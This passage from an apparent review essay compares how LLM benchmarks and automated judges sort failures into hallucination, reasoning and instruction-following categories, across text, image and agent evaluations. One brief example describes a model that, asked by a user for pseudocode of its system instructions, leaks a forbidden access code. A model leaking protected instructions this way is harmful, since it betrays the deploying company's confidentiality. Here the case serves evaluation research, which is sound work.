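For questions with fixed answers, Wu and colleagues measure accuracy. For open-ended tasks, a judge gives a score s from 0 to 5. They convert both to a score S out of 100 and subtract it from 100 to get what they call the hallucination rate:

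S = 100 × accuracy, or S = 100 × s/5

H = 100 − S

The rate for each subset is the unweighted average of its tasks' rates, so a task with 49 questions counts as much as one with 370.

The judge scores summarising, simplifying and extracting information from dialogue, which are three of the reasoning subset's ten equally weighted tasks and account for 1,117 of its 2,995 questions. For these tasks, the judge is prompted to count unsupported claims in the output. PRISM records an invented figure in a summary as a reasoning error, although it would be a hallucination under most of the definitions discussed so far.

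Wu and colleagues compared their GPT-4o judge with five experts on only 100 programming questions. On average, its scores differed from the experts' mean score by 0.07 points. That is close agreement, but grading code is very different from finding unsupported claims in a summary.

### The results

Wu and colleagues tested 24 models, the newest from late 2025. The table gives H for five of them.

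| Model | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Reasoning error | Instruction-following error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8 | 6.4 | 19.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 5.6 | 24.7 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.8 | 6.2 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.2 | 18.4 | 54.0 | 32.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average over the four subsets and the lowest rate of knowledge errors, but it ranked eleventh on instruction following. Models that made few knowledge errors were only slightly more likely to do well on instructions (rank correlation 0.26), but much more likely to do well on reasoning (0.68). This is some evidence that PRISM's instruction subset measures something different from the other three.

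However, the instruction rates may include grading errors. In one task, models have to produce features such as titles, bullet lists and section dividers. All 24 models scored between 29% and 48% on it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36%, only 7 points more than Llama 3 8B, which failed twice as often on the subset as a whole. This narrow range suggests that the grading may reject correct outputs. The task accounts for about 3.5 of the 15.8 points in Claude Opus 4.5's rate. *Measuring what Matters* advises researchers to check any automated extraction of answers for accuracy and bias, and this task seems worth checking.

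### When a subset tests more than one failure

Some questions in *PRISM* show how hard it is to isolate one failure. One question in the instruction subset asks why 32 grams of almonds contain 396 calories and tells the model not to use commas. The premise is false, because even 32 grams of pure fat would contain only about 290 calories. The stored reference has fields for constraints, such as word counts and keywords, but contains nothing about almonds. A grader with only this reference could pass an invented explanation as long as it has no commas.

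In one sample from the prompts that Wu and colleagues publish, the task is to multiply 8 by 9 and write the result in capitals, without digits and without the letter E. The sample output, "SIXTY-TWO", satisfies all three constraints but is wrong. The product is 72, and "SEVENTY-TWO" contains the letter E, so following the instructions requires a wrong answer.

Instruction following also affects the knowledge subsets. Several prompts for the missing-knowledge questions tell the model to return a fixed marker when it lacks the information. A model that says so in a full sentence instead has answered honestly but broken the format. A low rate on this subset therefore shows that a model declines when it should and in the required form, not that it knows more.

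One task in the knowledge-error subset is to decide whether two sentences use a word such as "thread" in the same sense. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on world knowledge, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model has learned a false fact.

To reduce this kind of problem, Wu and colleagues had both a model and experts screen for questions that test more than one failure. They aim to isolate each failure only as far as possible, and these examples show that some overlap remains, though not how common it is. An evaluator could measure the overlap by having people label a sample of the failed outputs by type of error and comparing their labels with the subsets the questions came from.

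### How strong are the reported trade-offs?

The strongest evidence for the trade-offs that Wu and colleagues report is the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B described earlier. After training on worked mathematics problems, the model made more factual and instruction errors, and its failure rate on the missing-knowledge subset rose from 12.0% to 29.6%.

The evidence that learning to follow instructions damages reasoning is very weak. Compared with the base model, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B reduced instruction errors by 1.52 points and increased the failure rate in mathematics by 0.18 points. That increase amounts to one question out of 559, since the base model answered 28 correctly and the instruction-tuned model answered 27.

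The effects of the mathematics training are far too large to dismiss in this way, but their cause is unclear. Many of the knowledge questions require a one-word answer or the fixed marker. If the training made the model write long worked solutions to every question, its failure rate would rise on all of these questions even if it had forgotten nothing. An evaluator can't distinguish this from lost knowledge using the subset alone, and would have to check the outputs, for example against lists of expected errors like those in KCIF.

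### Supplying what was missing

Another way to test an error label is to remove the supposed cause and ask the question again. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean language models, does this for labels from a judge, GPT-5.4, which classified 5,808 wrong answers from three models. The judge could list several causes in order of importance, but it gave only one for 85% of the answers. The analysis uses the first cause listed for each answer.

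The researchers then gave two of the models the relevant knowledge and retested them on 702 questions where the judge had blamed either a lack of knowledge or a failure to apply it. The models corrected more of the errors attributed to missing knowledge than of those attributed to a failure to apply it, so the labels contained some information. But they also corrected most of the errors in the second group. Either many of those labels were wrong or incomplete, or the added knowledge made the questions much easier to reason about. The researchers treat the result as diagnostic evidence and don't claim to have found the definitive cause of each error.

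The same method would work for instructions. An evaluator could drop the added instruction, as KCIF's baselines do, and see whether the model gets the question right. This takes at least one more run for each failure, but it tests directly whether the instruction caused the failure, whereas a judge only infers the cause from the output.

### Tasks without a list of wrong answers

Murthy and colleagues point out that real requests often combine a question with an operation on its answer, such as replacing the third item in a list or using a value from a data file. This is a fair defence of the general design, but spelling answers backwards is an odd choice of operation. Few users ask for it, and a model may understand the instruction but be unable to carry it out, as with the word counts in the FaithQA poems. That is still an instruction-following failure, but it probably needs a different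 remedy from an ignored instruction. Printing the text of an option instead of its letter is a more natural test, and even that reduced performance by about 20% on average.

Open-ended tasks are a more serious limit. Murthy and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because longer answers might need a complex judge. In the earlier annual report example, a program can count the bullets in a summary, but no list could contain every revenue figure a model might invent. A test could use a program to check the bullet limit and a judge to check the figures.

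For generated images, even checking whether the instruction was followed often requires a judge. Countless different images would match the earlier caption about a woman kneading bread, so a program can't compare the output with a stored list. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that *PRISM* covers only text.

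## Generated images: missing what was asked and adding what was not

Suppose a user asks a text-to-image model for a bowl of four apples, and the image shows a bowl with three apples and an orange. Some researchers call only the unrequested orange a hallucination, some only the missing apple, and some both. The judge can check the image only against the prompt, whereas a judge of answers about a supplied image can also check them against that image.

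### Three uses of "hallucination"

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, reserve the word for what a model adds beyond the prompt. Let O be the set of objects that the prompt specifies. If the image contains a non-empty set of objects O′ such that

O′ ∩ O = ∅

then O′ is an object hallucination. In the example, O contains the bowl and the apples, and O′ contains the orange. The missing apple is an alignment error, meaning that the image fails to match something the prompt requested, so it corresponds to an instruction-following failure. Kasaei and Rohban also define attribute hallucinations (a property that the prompt does not imply) and relation hallucinations (a relation that it does not entail, such as a leash when the prompt mentions only a man and a dog).

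They object that existing metrics check only whether the requested things appear, so an image of four apples and an orange could get a perfect score. Their own definition also has a gap, because sets don't record quantities. If O lists kinds of object, a fifth apple doesn't count as a hallucination, even though the user asked for neither it nor the orange.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, use a broader definition for a detector that covers text, images, video and audio. An output is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or does not support:

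Hallucinate(ŷ | x) = 1 if ∃ φ(ŷ) ∉ G, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the prompt, ŷ is the image, φ(ŷ) is any claim that can be extracted from the image, and G is the set of facts that follow from the prompt. Neither "the bowl contains an orange" nor "the bowl contains three apples" is in G, so both faults are hallucinations under this definition, which has no separate category for a missed instruction.

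For generated images, however, the detector tests instruction following instead of applying this formula. GPT-4.1 splits the prompt, rather than the image, into claims, and other models check whether the image shows each one. For the example, the claims might be that there is a bowl, that it contains apples and that there are four of them. The last claim is false, so the detector should flag the image, but only because an apple is missing. No claim mentions an orange, so an image with four apples and an orange would pass, although the formula calls it a hallucination.

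*InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 411 prompts, uses "hallucination" in a third way, for content that "contradicts or omits a requirement stated explicitly in the prompt". Under this definition, the missing apple is a hallucination, but the added orange alone is not, because the prompt never says that the bowl contains nothing else. This is almost the reverse of Kasaei and Rohban's usage.

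The instructions for the judge in *InfiHall-Bench* don't quite match this definition. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, is a model that reads images. It gives each image an overall score from 0 to 10 and a separate score for each skill that the prompt tests. The overall scale reserves 1 to 3 for "strong hallucinations or missing key content", which suggests that missing content is not a hallucination. The judge could lower the overall score because of an added orange, but four of the five skills (attributes, spatial relations, actions and object parts) don't cover extra objects. The fifth, scene consistency, might. The example could not appear in the benchmark because the rules for writing prompts exclude counting.

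To see how much the choice of definition matters, suppose a model generates 100 images for the apple prompt. Of these, 40 are correct, 30 have three apples and nothing extra, 20 have all four apples and an orange, and 10 have three apples and an orange.

| Definition | Missing apple | Orange | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasaei and Rohban | Alignment error | Hallucination | 30% |
| *OmniHallu*, by its formula | Hallucination | Hallucination | 60% |
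| *OmniHallu*, by its detector | Hallucination | Not checked | 40% |
| *InfiHall-Bench* | Hallucination | Breaks no explicit requirement | 40% |

The image prompt in Continual-NExT, which records an image with both faults as an instruction failure, would give 20%.

### Which additions are errors?

The 30% for Kasaei and Rohban is based on the assumption that only additions like the orange matter. Taken literally, their definition, like the Continual-NExT image prompt, would make nearly every image a hallucination because of details such as the table under the bowl or the colour of the apples. Kasaei and Rohban accept that some additions, such as a child reading when the prompt mentions only a child and a book, are "not errors per se", but they give no rule for deciding which additions are errors.

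A rule that excuses only the unrequested details an image can't do without is too strict. If the prompt asks for a bowl of apples, the rule would excuse the apples' colour and count an added orange as an error, but it would also count a window in the background as an error.

A better rule might be to ask whether the addition changes something the prompt describes. "A bowl of four apples" describes the contents of the bowl, so an orange in the bowl changes them, while an orange on a distant shelf does not. This rule is probably closer to what a user would complain about. But it assumes the prompt lists everything in the bowl, and in that case the orange also breaks an implied instruction, as an invented figure in a summary can.

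Neither rule works for the attribute examples. Kasaei and Rohban point out that the prompt "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat. A single image of a male doctor is not wrong, since any image of a doctor has to show a particular person. But if 95 of 100 images show men, the model is assuming something the user did not state. To detect this, a judge would have to see many images from the same prompt, and someone would have to decide what mix of doctors to expect. The formal definition applies to one image at a time, so it would label each doctor a hallucination.

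To check for added objects, an evaluator could write a specific question before generating the image, such as "Does the bowl contain anything other than apples?" This is easy to answer but covers only the additions the evaluator thought of. A more thorough method would have one model list everything in the image and another decide which items conflict with the prompt. This method would follow the formula in *OmniHallu* more closely than the paper's own detector does. However, the first model could hallucinate, and the second would still need a rule for deciding whether items such as the table and the window conflict with the prompt.

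The evaluator could also put the exclusion in the prompt by asking for four apples and no other fruit. Several benchmarks have prompts of this kind, such as one for a snowman without a carrot nose. These prompts specify exactly what the judge should check for, but an orange in the image then breaks an explicit instruction. The test therefore measures instruction following and can't show how often a model adds unrequested things when the prompt doesn't forbid them.

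### Sorting the failures of one model

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UReason*, are among the few who report separate shares for misread instructions and hallucinated content in images. They tested unified models that write out their reasoning before generating an image. The prompts don't state the target directly. For example, an arithmetic prompt might say that a bowl held six apples and someone took two, so the image should show four. They sorted the failures of one model, Bagel, into four types.

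| Type | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | The written reasoning reaches the wrong result | 5.8% |
| Instruction misinterpretation | The model mistakes the basic intent, for example by drawing the text of a program instead of the object it describes | 10.6% |
| Concept hallucination | The image introduces objects or concepts that the prompt did not specify | 8.2% |
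| Task-specific error | The reasoning is right, but the image gets a count, position, attribute or piece of text wrong | 75.4% |

The image with three apples and an orange fits two of these types. The wrong count is a task-specific error, and the orange is a concept hallucination. The shares add up to 100%, so each failure apparently received one label, but the error analysis gives no rule for labeling a failure that fits two types. If the wrong count usually took priority, the 8.2% for concept hallucination would leave out many images with added objects.

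The label "instruction misinterpretation" is also much narrower than instruction-following failure. An image with the wrong number of apples is not what the user asked for, whether or not the model understood the request. Counting task-specific errors as instruction-following failures raises the share of such failures from 10.6% to 86.0%, and counting reasoning errors as well raises it to 91.8%.

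The narrow label is still useful, because most of these failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding. Bagel's written reasoning was correct 93.4% of the time, but only 17.8% of the images it generated after reasoning were correct. When Yang, Shi and colleagues gave the model only the final description it had written for itself, without the original prompt or the intermediate reasoning, accuracy rose to 62.6%, apparently because the extra text had interfered with image generation. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, since repeating the final description eight times lowered accuracy by only 6 points. Leaving out the extra text would therefore help with many of these failures, but teaching the model to understand instructions better would not.

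### Fixing the failure mode in advance

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, avoid having to sort failures afterwards. They defined 27 failure modes, such as wrong counts, wrong colours and ignored negations, and wrote 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each one. Every prompt has exactly one failure mode attached to it, much as every question in *PRISM* belongs to one subset. The judge only has to decide whether that failure is present, which takes three steps:

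1. Llama 3 70B, a language model, turns the prompt into a question suited to its failure mode, such as "How many apples are there?"
2. Molmo 72B, a model that reads images, answers the question without seeing the original prompt.
3. Llama compares the answer with the prompt and decides whether the image has failed.

When Hayes and colleagues showed the prompt to the model that reads the image, it became more likely to confirm that the image was accurate, and its performance dropped on some failure modes. A judge told that the user wanted four apples may report four even if the image shows a different number. Many other judges, including the one in *InfiHall-Bench*, do receive the prompt.

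The failure modes don't separate omissions from additions. If the prompt asks for four apples, three apples and five apples are both counting errors, and asking how many apples there are won't reveal an orange that wasn't requested. The negation mode comes closest to testing for additions, with prompts such as "a park without trees", but these prompts explicitly rule out the addition.

On average, the judge agreed with people on 67.4% of images. VQAScore, an older metric that estimates how likely an image is to match its prompt, agreed on 57.7%. These figures are hard to interpret without a correction for chance. People judged about two thirds of all the images to be failures, so a judge that always reported a failure would have agreed with them on about 67% of the full set. Hayes and colleagues tested agreement only on prompts where at least one model succeeded and at least one failed. Successes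 should be more common there, so their judge probably does better than one that always reports a failure, but they don't report by how much.

The best results raise a similar doubt. Hayes and colleagues describe the judge as near-human at counting objects and checking long text. In their main results, however, people marked every image from all five generators as a failure on both modes, so a judge that always reported a failure would have agreed with them perfectly. The rule for selecting prompts should also have removed both modes from the agreement test, so it isn't clear which images these results describe. On the "surreal" mode, where success is more a matter of opinion, the judge disagreed with people on more than half of the images.

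### How well judges agree with people

Three other studies compare automated judgments of images with human judgments. *MMMG* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests generation of images, audio and mixed outputs, with checks designed for each task. *UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) grades models' combined text and image answers against a list of criteria. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026), people and models compare pairs of images. None of the judges in the table had to choose between categories of error.

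| Evaluation | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *MMMG*, images | One concrete criterion, usually as a question about the image | 94.8% |
| *UReason* | One concrete criterion, met or not | 0.924 |
| *UEval*, text and images | Each item on a list of concrete criteria, met or not | About 90% |
| *FineGRAIN* | One preselected failure mode, present or absent | 67.4% |
| *OmniHallu*, images from text | Each claim in the prompt, shown or not | Macro-F1 of 81.8 |
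| Parthasarathy and colleagues | Which of two images is better on an attribute, and by how much | Kappa of 0.11 to 0.23 for GPT-4o |

The average for *MMMG* over all types of output is 94.3%. On counting, GPT-4o answers a multiple-choice question about how many of the requested objects the image contains, with options from "less than 3" to "more than 6". For the example, the right choice is 3, and the image fails. GPT-4o agreed with people on 97.5% of the counting images and on all the images where the prompt excluded an object. The human check used only 40 images for each of these tasks, so 97.5% means one disagreement. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, agreed with people on only 55% of the counting images.

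These high figures partly reflect which tasks Yao and colleagues kept. They began with 76 types of task and dropped those without a reliable automatic check, along with a few they considered unrealistic. They also tested individual instructions and kept only those that at least one method could grade much as people did. For example, GPT-4o could count fewer than seven objects accurately but made mistakes with more than ten. The 94.3% also uses whichever judge agreed best with people on each task. It shows that a judge can be dependable when the evaluator has chosen a question it can answer, but not that it can identify what is wrong with an arbitrary image.

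Yao and colleagues also found that the wording of the question affects the judge's answer. A judge asked whether an image shows a basketball with a cube shape may overlook the shape and accept an ordinary ball. Adding "instead of a sphere" makes it reject the ball. By analogy, a judge asked about "four apples and no other fruit" should be more likely to detect the orange than one asked about "four apples", though they did not test this case.

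For *UEval*, people checked 10% of the answers from one model, GPT-5-Thinking, and agreed with the judge on about 90% of the criteria. If the people and the judge each passed about two thirds of the criteria, which is roughly that model's average score, chance agreement would be about 56% and kappa about 0.78, which is good. But about half of the criteria concern text, and the reported figure doesn't separate these from the image criteria, which could be harder to judge.

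Most of the criteria also describe what an answer should contain. In one case, the user asked why people can stand on the Statue of Liberty and requested an image. Gemini 2.5 Flash drew a nonexistent platform above the statue. A criterion about the inside of the crown would fail the image for leaving that out, but the invented platform would go unrecorded unless another criterion covered it.

Even with concrete criteria, scores depend on which model is the judge. Li and colleagues had six models grade the same GPT-5-Thinking answers. The scores ranged from 80.0 to 85.5 on questions about famous buildings, and from 45.4 to 74.3 on step-by-step guides to using technology. Li and colleagues recommend three of the judges because their scores are similar, but two of those three, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Thinking, differ by 11.6 points on the technology guides.

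The macro-F1 of 81.8 for *OmniHallu* excludes disputed cases, because Yang, Li and colleagues removed the 24.3% of samples on which the three annotators did not fully agree. Agreement on images was already high before this step, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.89. Much of the detector's advantage depends on GPT-5.2, which makes the final decision. With GPT-4.1 in that role, the score falls to 76.8, slightly below the 78.5 of an older method that also uses GPT-4.1.

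Parthasarathy and colleagues report much lower agreement, partly because their task is harder. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images on a five-point scale, rating six attributes and overall quality. GPT-4o agreed with them most on object adherence (whether the requested objects are present), but kappa was only 0.229 there and 0.176 for overall quality. When college students rated some of the same material, their kappa with the researchers ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on the attribute, well above GPT-4o's best. The study's judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

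The study also found that people's overall ratings were strongly correlated with every attribute except object adherence, while those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closely tied to object adherence. A person might prefer an attractive picture of three apples and an orange to a dull one of four apples, while Claude might prefer the dull one. An overall preference is therefore a poor substitute for asking how many apples there are and whether the bowl contains anything else.

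## Rules for errors that fit two categories

*UReason* gave each failed image one label in its error analysis but had no rule for failures that fit two types. Other evaluations from 2026 include such rules, mostly for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or code interpreter.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a company's third-quarter revenue and reply with just the number. The agent fails to find the figure, makes one up and puts it in a full sentence. Under Continual-NExT's rule, the judge would record only an instruction-following failure, even though the figure is also invented.

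### Taking the first cause in an order

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on visual puzzles about spatial relations such as connection and enclosure. In one puzzle, the model sees numbered sheep among fences and must identify which can escape. In another, it must move the ends of some ropes until none of them cross. A program computes the reference, which is either the correct answer or the condition for success.

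The researchers analysed 910 failures by two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5-241B, using seven categories: instruction following, task understanding, perception (misreading the picture), predicting the state of the scene, topological invariance, violating the puzzle's dynamics, and action planning. There is no hallucination category, so mentioning a fence that isn't in the picture would presumably count as a perception error. Each failure is labelled with only the first category, in a fixed causal order, that explains it.

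This rule affects how the two models compare. On the reasoning questions, perception errors make up 58.9% of Gemini's failures and 36.1% of InternVL's, which suggests that Gemini's failures more often involve misreading the picture. But 46.4% of InternVL's failures are labeled as instruction-following errors, mostly because the response stopped before it reached an answer. Ge and colleagues describe their categories as running from instruction compliance to action planning, so instruction following probably comes first. In that case, any of those responses could also contain a perception error. If all of them did, perception errors would affect 82.5% of InternVL's failures and, by the same calculation, 80.0% of Gemini's.

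A response cut off at its length limit hasn't necessarily ignored an instruction, as with the unfinished calculations in KCIF. Agreement among three people who independently answered 200 of the puzzles was 0.89, but this figure covers their answers and doesn't test the error labels.

An order is easier to justify when each step depends on the one before. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, study what happens when instructions from different sources conflict. A system instruction from the company that deploys a model outranks a user's request, which in turn outranks text from a tool. If I is the set of all instructions in a conversation, the model should follow only the active set

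A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I outranks i and conflicts with it}

A program first checks whether the response complies with the higher-ranking instruction. If it doesn't, a judge reads the model's written reasoning, and the failure goes to the first stage that broke:

1. Identification: the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction in A.
2. Conflict resolution: the reasoning finds the relevant instructions but works out the wrong A.
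3. Realization: the reasoning gets A right, but the response violates it.

In one example, the system instruction forbids the model to reveal an access code, and the user asks for pseudocode that describes the system instructions. The error is a realization failure because the model notes in its reasoning that the access code must not appear, but then includes it in the pseudocode.

A model that has overlooked an instruction can't weigh it against another, so adding a conflict-resolution label to an identification failure would add little information. The order of the two stages still affects how the counts should be read. On tasks with rules about format and wording, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures were in conflict resolution when the conflicting messages were next to each other. When Kariyappa and Suh inserted four and then eight unrelated exchanges between the messages, identification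 failures became increasingly dominant. That doesn't mean the model became better at resolving conflicts, because it reached that stage less often.

Their judge answers separate questions about identification, resolution and final compliance, and the researchers then convert the answers into one label. An evaluator who keeps the separate answers can apply a different rule later without running the judge again, which isn't possible with Continual-NExT's single labels.

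The response in the revenue example invents a figure and puts it in a sentence, which is the wrong format. Correcting either error would leave the other, so the evaluator can choose which to put first.

### A primary label and a full list

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on data analysis. In each of 68 tasks, an agent answers roughly 33 consecutive requests about the same data, and later requests often rely on definitions or results from earlier ones. One judge compares each answer with a stored answer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then inspects the code and execution trace behind each wrong answer in a sample of the tasks. It labelled 3,207 wrong answers.

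Codex has seven categories. Four are for ordinary errors (statistical or domain reasoning, planning, instruction following and coding), and three are for errors that arise over a long session:

- Context memory: the agent forgets a rule from an earlier request.
- State management: the agent uses the wrong earlier result or version of the analysis.
- Cascade: the agent handles the current request correctly but builds on a result that was already wrong.

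For each wrong answer, Codex lists every category that applies and marks the one that most directly explains the error as primary. The prompt also has rules for particular cases.

| Case | Primary label | Also on the list |
|---|---|---|
| The request says which population to use for a percentile, and the agent uses another | Instruction following if the agent ignored the requirement, statistical if it misunderstood it | The other of the two |
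| The request calls for an earlier result, and the agent picks the wrong one | State management | Any other category that applies |
| The reply is empty or off-topic | Usually instruction following | Any other category that applies |
| The agent correctly uses a result that was already wrong | Cascade | Nothing |
| The agent uses such a result and also makes a new error | The new error | Cascade |

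In the percentile case, a request might ask how a player ranks among all players, and the agent might compare that player only with a shortlist. The rule determines which labels to list but not which one is primary, because Codex still has to infer from the trace whether the agent ignored the requirement or misunderstood it.

The prompt also instructs Codex not to label an error as instruction following just because the result violates the request. This avoids the ambiguity in Continual-NExT's definitions.

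When an answer contains both an inherited (cascade) error and a new one, the new one becomes primary. This is the reverse of taking the first cause, but it makes sense here because the earlier answer already has its own label, and making the inherited error primary again would count it twice. However, the primary labels then understate how far old errors spread. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 only inherit an error, 20 inherit one and also break an instruction, and 30 only break an instruction. Counting primary labels gives 50 cascade errors and 50 instruction errors, while counting every label gives 70 cascade errors and 50 instruction errors.

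Xu and colleagues report that the three long-session categories account for 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model, and that cascade is the largest of the three. If these shares count only each failure's primary label, the cascade share may understate how many failures involve an inherited error.

People checked the primary labels in two ways, each time on 200 wrong answers.

| Check | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
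|---|---|---|---|
| People chose a label without seeing Codex's | 81.5% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| People saw Codex's label and its evidence, then accepted or corrected it | 89.0% | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The first check is the better test, because seeing a plausible label makes people more likely to accept it. Its kappa is good, but its much lower macro-F1 suggests that some categories, probably the rarer ones, are unreliable. Only one person labelled each case, so the results don't show how often two people would have agreed. Neither check covered the full lists, where the scheme records a second error.

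### Counting every category that partly fits

*COCOABENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards counting an error under every category it fits. It has 153 tasks that combine web search, coding and reading images, such as working out an average petrol price from a year of receipts. A script compares the agent's final answer with the expected one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chooses from nine categories, grouped into reasoning and planning, tool use, and visual errors. Its instructions are to apply a category if the failure "partially or primarily" matches and to "err on the side of inclusion rather than exclusion".

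Two of the categories match the faults in the revenue example. "Format error" covers answers that lack the required tags or give only part of what was requested. "Tool result hallucination" includes making up the output of a tool that the agent never used.

By definition, a format error requires the agent to have found the correct answer, which strictly excludes an invented figure in the wrong format. The judge can apply the category to such a figure only because a partial match with the definition is enough. Two of the paper's examples give different labels to the same answer, "May, 26.0%", from the same agent on the same task of reading profit margins from a dashboard. In one, the answer counts as correct but incomplete and is labeled a format error, while in the other it counts as wrong, since the dashboard shows March and 15.3%, and is labeled a visual error.

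Some overlaps are harder to avoid. One agent tried to look up citation counts for certain papers, but the website showed an anti-bot page. The agent mistook this page for the citation record and reported zero citations. The paper classifies the case as "anti-bot barriers" but describes the answer as hallucinated. A more inclusive judge could add "tool result hallucination", while a less inclusive one would record only the barrier.

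The paper reports each category as a share of all the labels the judge gave, not of failed runs. Reasoning and planning account for 54% of the labels, visual errors for 29% and tool use for 17%. Suppose 40 of 100 failed runs contain an invented value. Invention makes up 40% of the labels if the judge gives one label per run, but only 20% if it gives two different labels per run, even though the agent invented just as much. A model that makes many kinds of mistakes in each run will therefore appear to have less of a problem with each kind.

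The charts also give the raw count for each category, so readers can divide by the number of failed runs instead. Dividing this way doesn't work for the three broad groups, because one run may have two labels from the same group. The paper gives the number of failed runs as 712 in the text and 722 in the main chart.

The researchers did not compare the judge's labels with human labels. This matters most for visual errors, because they removed the screenshots from the record the judge reads. The judge has to infer from the text alone whether an agent misread an image.

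### Accepting any one of several labels

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a phone or computer from screenshots. At each step, the agent writes out its reasoning and chooses an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates. The reference is everything available to the agent at that step, including the screenshot, the instruction and earlier actions.

Their definition of hallucination is broad, like that of Huang and colleagues, and has eight types. Four are perception errors, such as seeing a button that isn't there. The other four are reasoning errors:

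- Instruction: the agent ignores the instruction for the current step.
- Context: the agent contradicts its list of allowed actions, the history or its own reasoning.
- Logic: the agent's reasoning doesn't hold together.
- Fact: the agent makes up information that it lacks.

Some format errors count as context errors here rather than instruction errors. This includes cases where the agent issues a command that isn't on its list of allowed actions or types something other than the exact text it was told to enter. The rate of instruction errors therefore leaves out some failures that the other evaluations would include.

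Because error types often occur together, human annotators can give an output up to three labels. They link the labels with "and" if there are separate errors, or with "or" if one error has several possible explanations. In one case, an agent meant to click the "Layers" button but clicked an unrelated part of the map. It may have mistaken what the button looked like, got its position wrong, or failed to carry out its own plan, so all three labels are acceptable. In a similar case, the agent had described the button correctly, which ruled out the first explanation.

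The judge gives only one label, for the first hallucination it encounters, and Jin and colleagues mark it as correct if that label is anywhere in the human set. For N outputs, the judge's accuracy is

C = (number of outputs where the judge's label is in the human set) / N

Giving full credit for matching any one acceptable label is fair when the labels are linked with "or", because any of them is a complete answer. When "and" links them, a judge that names one error and misses the other still gets full credit. Accepting more labels also makes the test easier. With nine options, including one for no serious hallucination, a random guess is right 11% of the time if one label is acceptable and 33% of the time if three are.

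Gemini 3 Flash scored 81.4% on this test, Seed-1.8 68.8% and Qwen3-VL Plus 60.0%. These figures may be too high, because the human labels were not fully independent of the judges. When several judges failed on the same case, the annotators read the judges' reasoning and could add a judge's label to the set if they all found it reasonable. Jin and colleagues argue that this corrects mistakes in the human labels. It probably does, but it can only raise the scores of the judges whose labels the annotators accept.

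When the judge names the first error it finds, the order of its checks can also act as an unstated precedence rule. The prompt tells the judge to check perception first and reasoning second. If the judge follows that order, an output that misreads the screen and also ignores the instruction will usually count as a perception error. The overall hallucination rate stays the same, since both types count towards it, but the measured share of instruction-following errors will be too low.

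### Checking that the output really failed

If a correct answer is wrongly marked as a failure, a judge asked to explain it may describe an error that never happened. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people checked 221 answers that the first judge had marked wrong and found that 9 were right. At that rate, about 130 of the 3,207 answers that Codex labelled would contain no error, but the prompt Codex received has no category for a correct answer.

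Before the main test, *COCOABENCH* ran several agents on an early version, read the logs to separate agents' mistakes from badly designed tasks, and removed tasks that remained ambiguous. This makes unfair failures less likely, but the judge's prompt still begins by stating that the agent has failed.

Kariyappa and Suh use their judge to assess whether the final response complies, even though a program has already checked this. A disagreement between the two could reveal an unfair failure, but they show the judge the program's verdict, which makes disagreement less likely.

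Jin and colleagues ran the most thorough check. An agent told to go back to the previous screen can press the system's back button or click an arrow in the app, but the stored answer contains only one. The annotators accept either action. But if the instruction specifically says to click the back button on the screen, pressing the system button counts as an instruction error. The researchers kept valid alternatives in the judges' test so that a judge couldn't score well by flagging every mismatch with the stored answer.

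The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about a third of the test cases had no serious hallucination. Gemini 3 Flash still reported a hallucination in roughly a fifth of these cases, and GPT-4o in about two fifths.

### The same reply under each rule

Two of the evaluations need a slightly different version of the revenue example. In the version for Kariyappa and Suh, the system instruction requires only a number, and the user then asks for a full sentence. In the version for Jin and colleagues, the agent has to type the revenue figure into a form, and it types an invented figure using a command that isn't on its list.

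| Evaluation | Label or labels | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Continual-NExT | Instruction-following failure | A missed instruction takes priority |
| Ge and colleagues | Instruction following, if it comes first in the order | Errors have a causal order |
| Kariyappa and Suh | The stage where the model lost the format requirement | Each stage depends on the one before |
| Xu and colleagues | Instruction following, plus any category that explains the invented figure | One error is primary, but all should be listed |
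| *COCOABENCH* | Format error and tool result hallucination | Every error counts equally |
| Jin and colleagues, annotators | Context and fact hallucination | More than one label can be right |
| Jin and colleagues, judge | Whichever of those two it encounters first | Any one correct label is enough |

Xu and colleagues have no category for invented values, so Codex would have to label the cause of the invention, such as skipping a requested step. The first judge in their study ignores formatting, so the reply fails only because of the invented figure, yet the most obvious label is instruction following.

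If an agent gave 100 replies like this one, the hallucination rate would be zero under the first four rules, because none has a label that would record the invention. Under the *COCOABENCH* rule, all 100 runs would count as containing a hallucination, but hallucination would make up only 50% of the labels. Under Jin and colleagues' rule, the rate would be 100%, even if every figure were correct and only the command were wrong.

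## Where judges and people assign different categories

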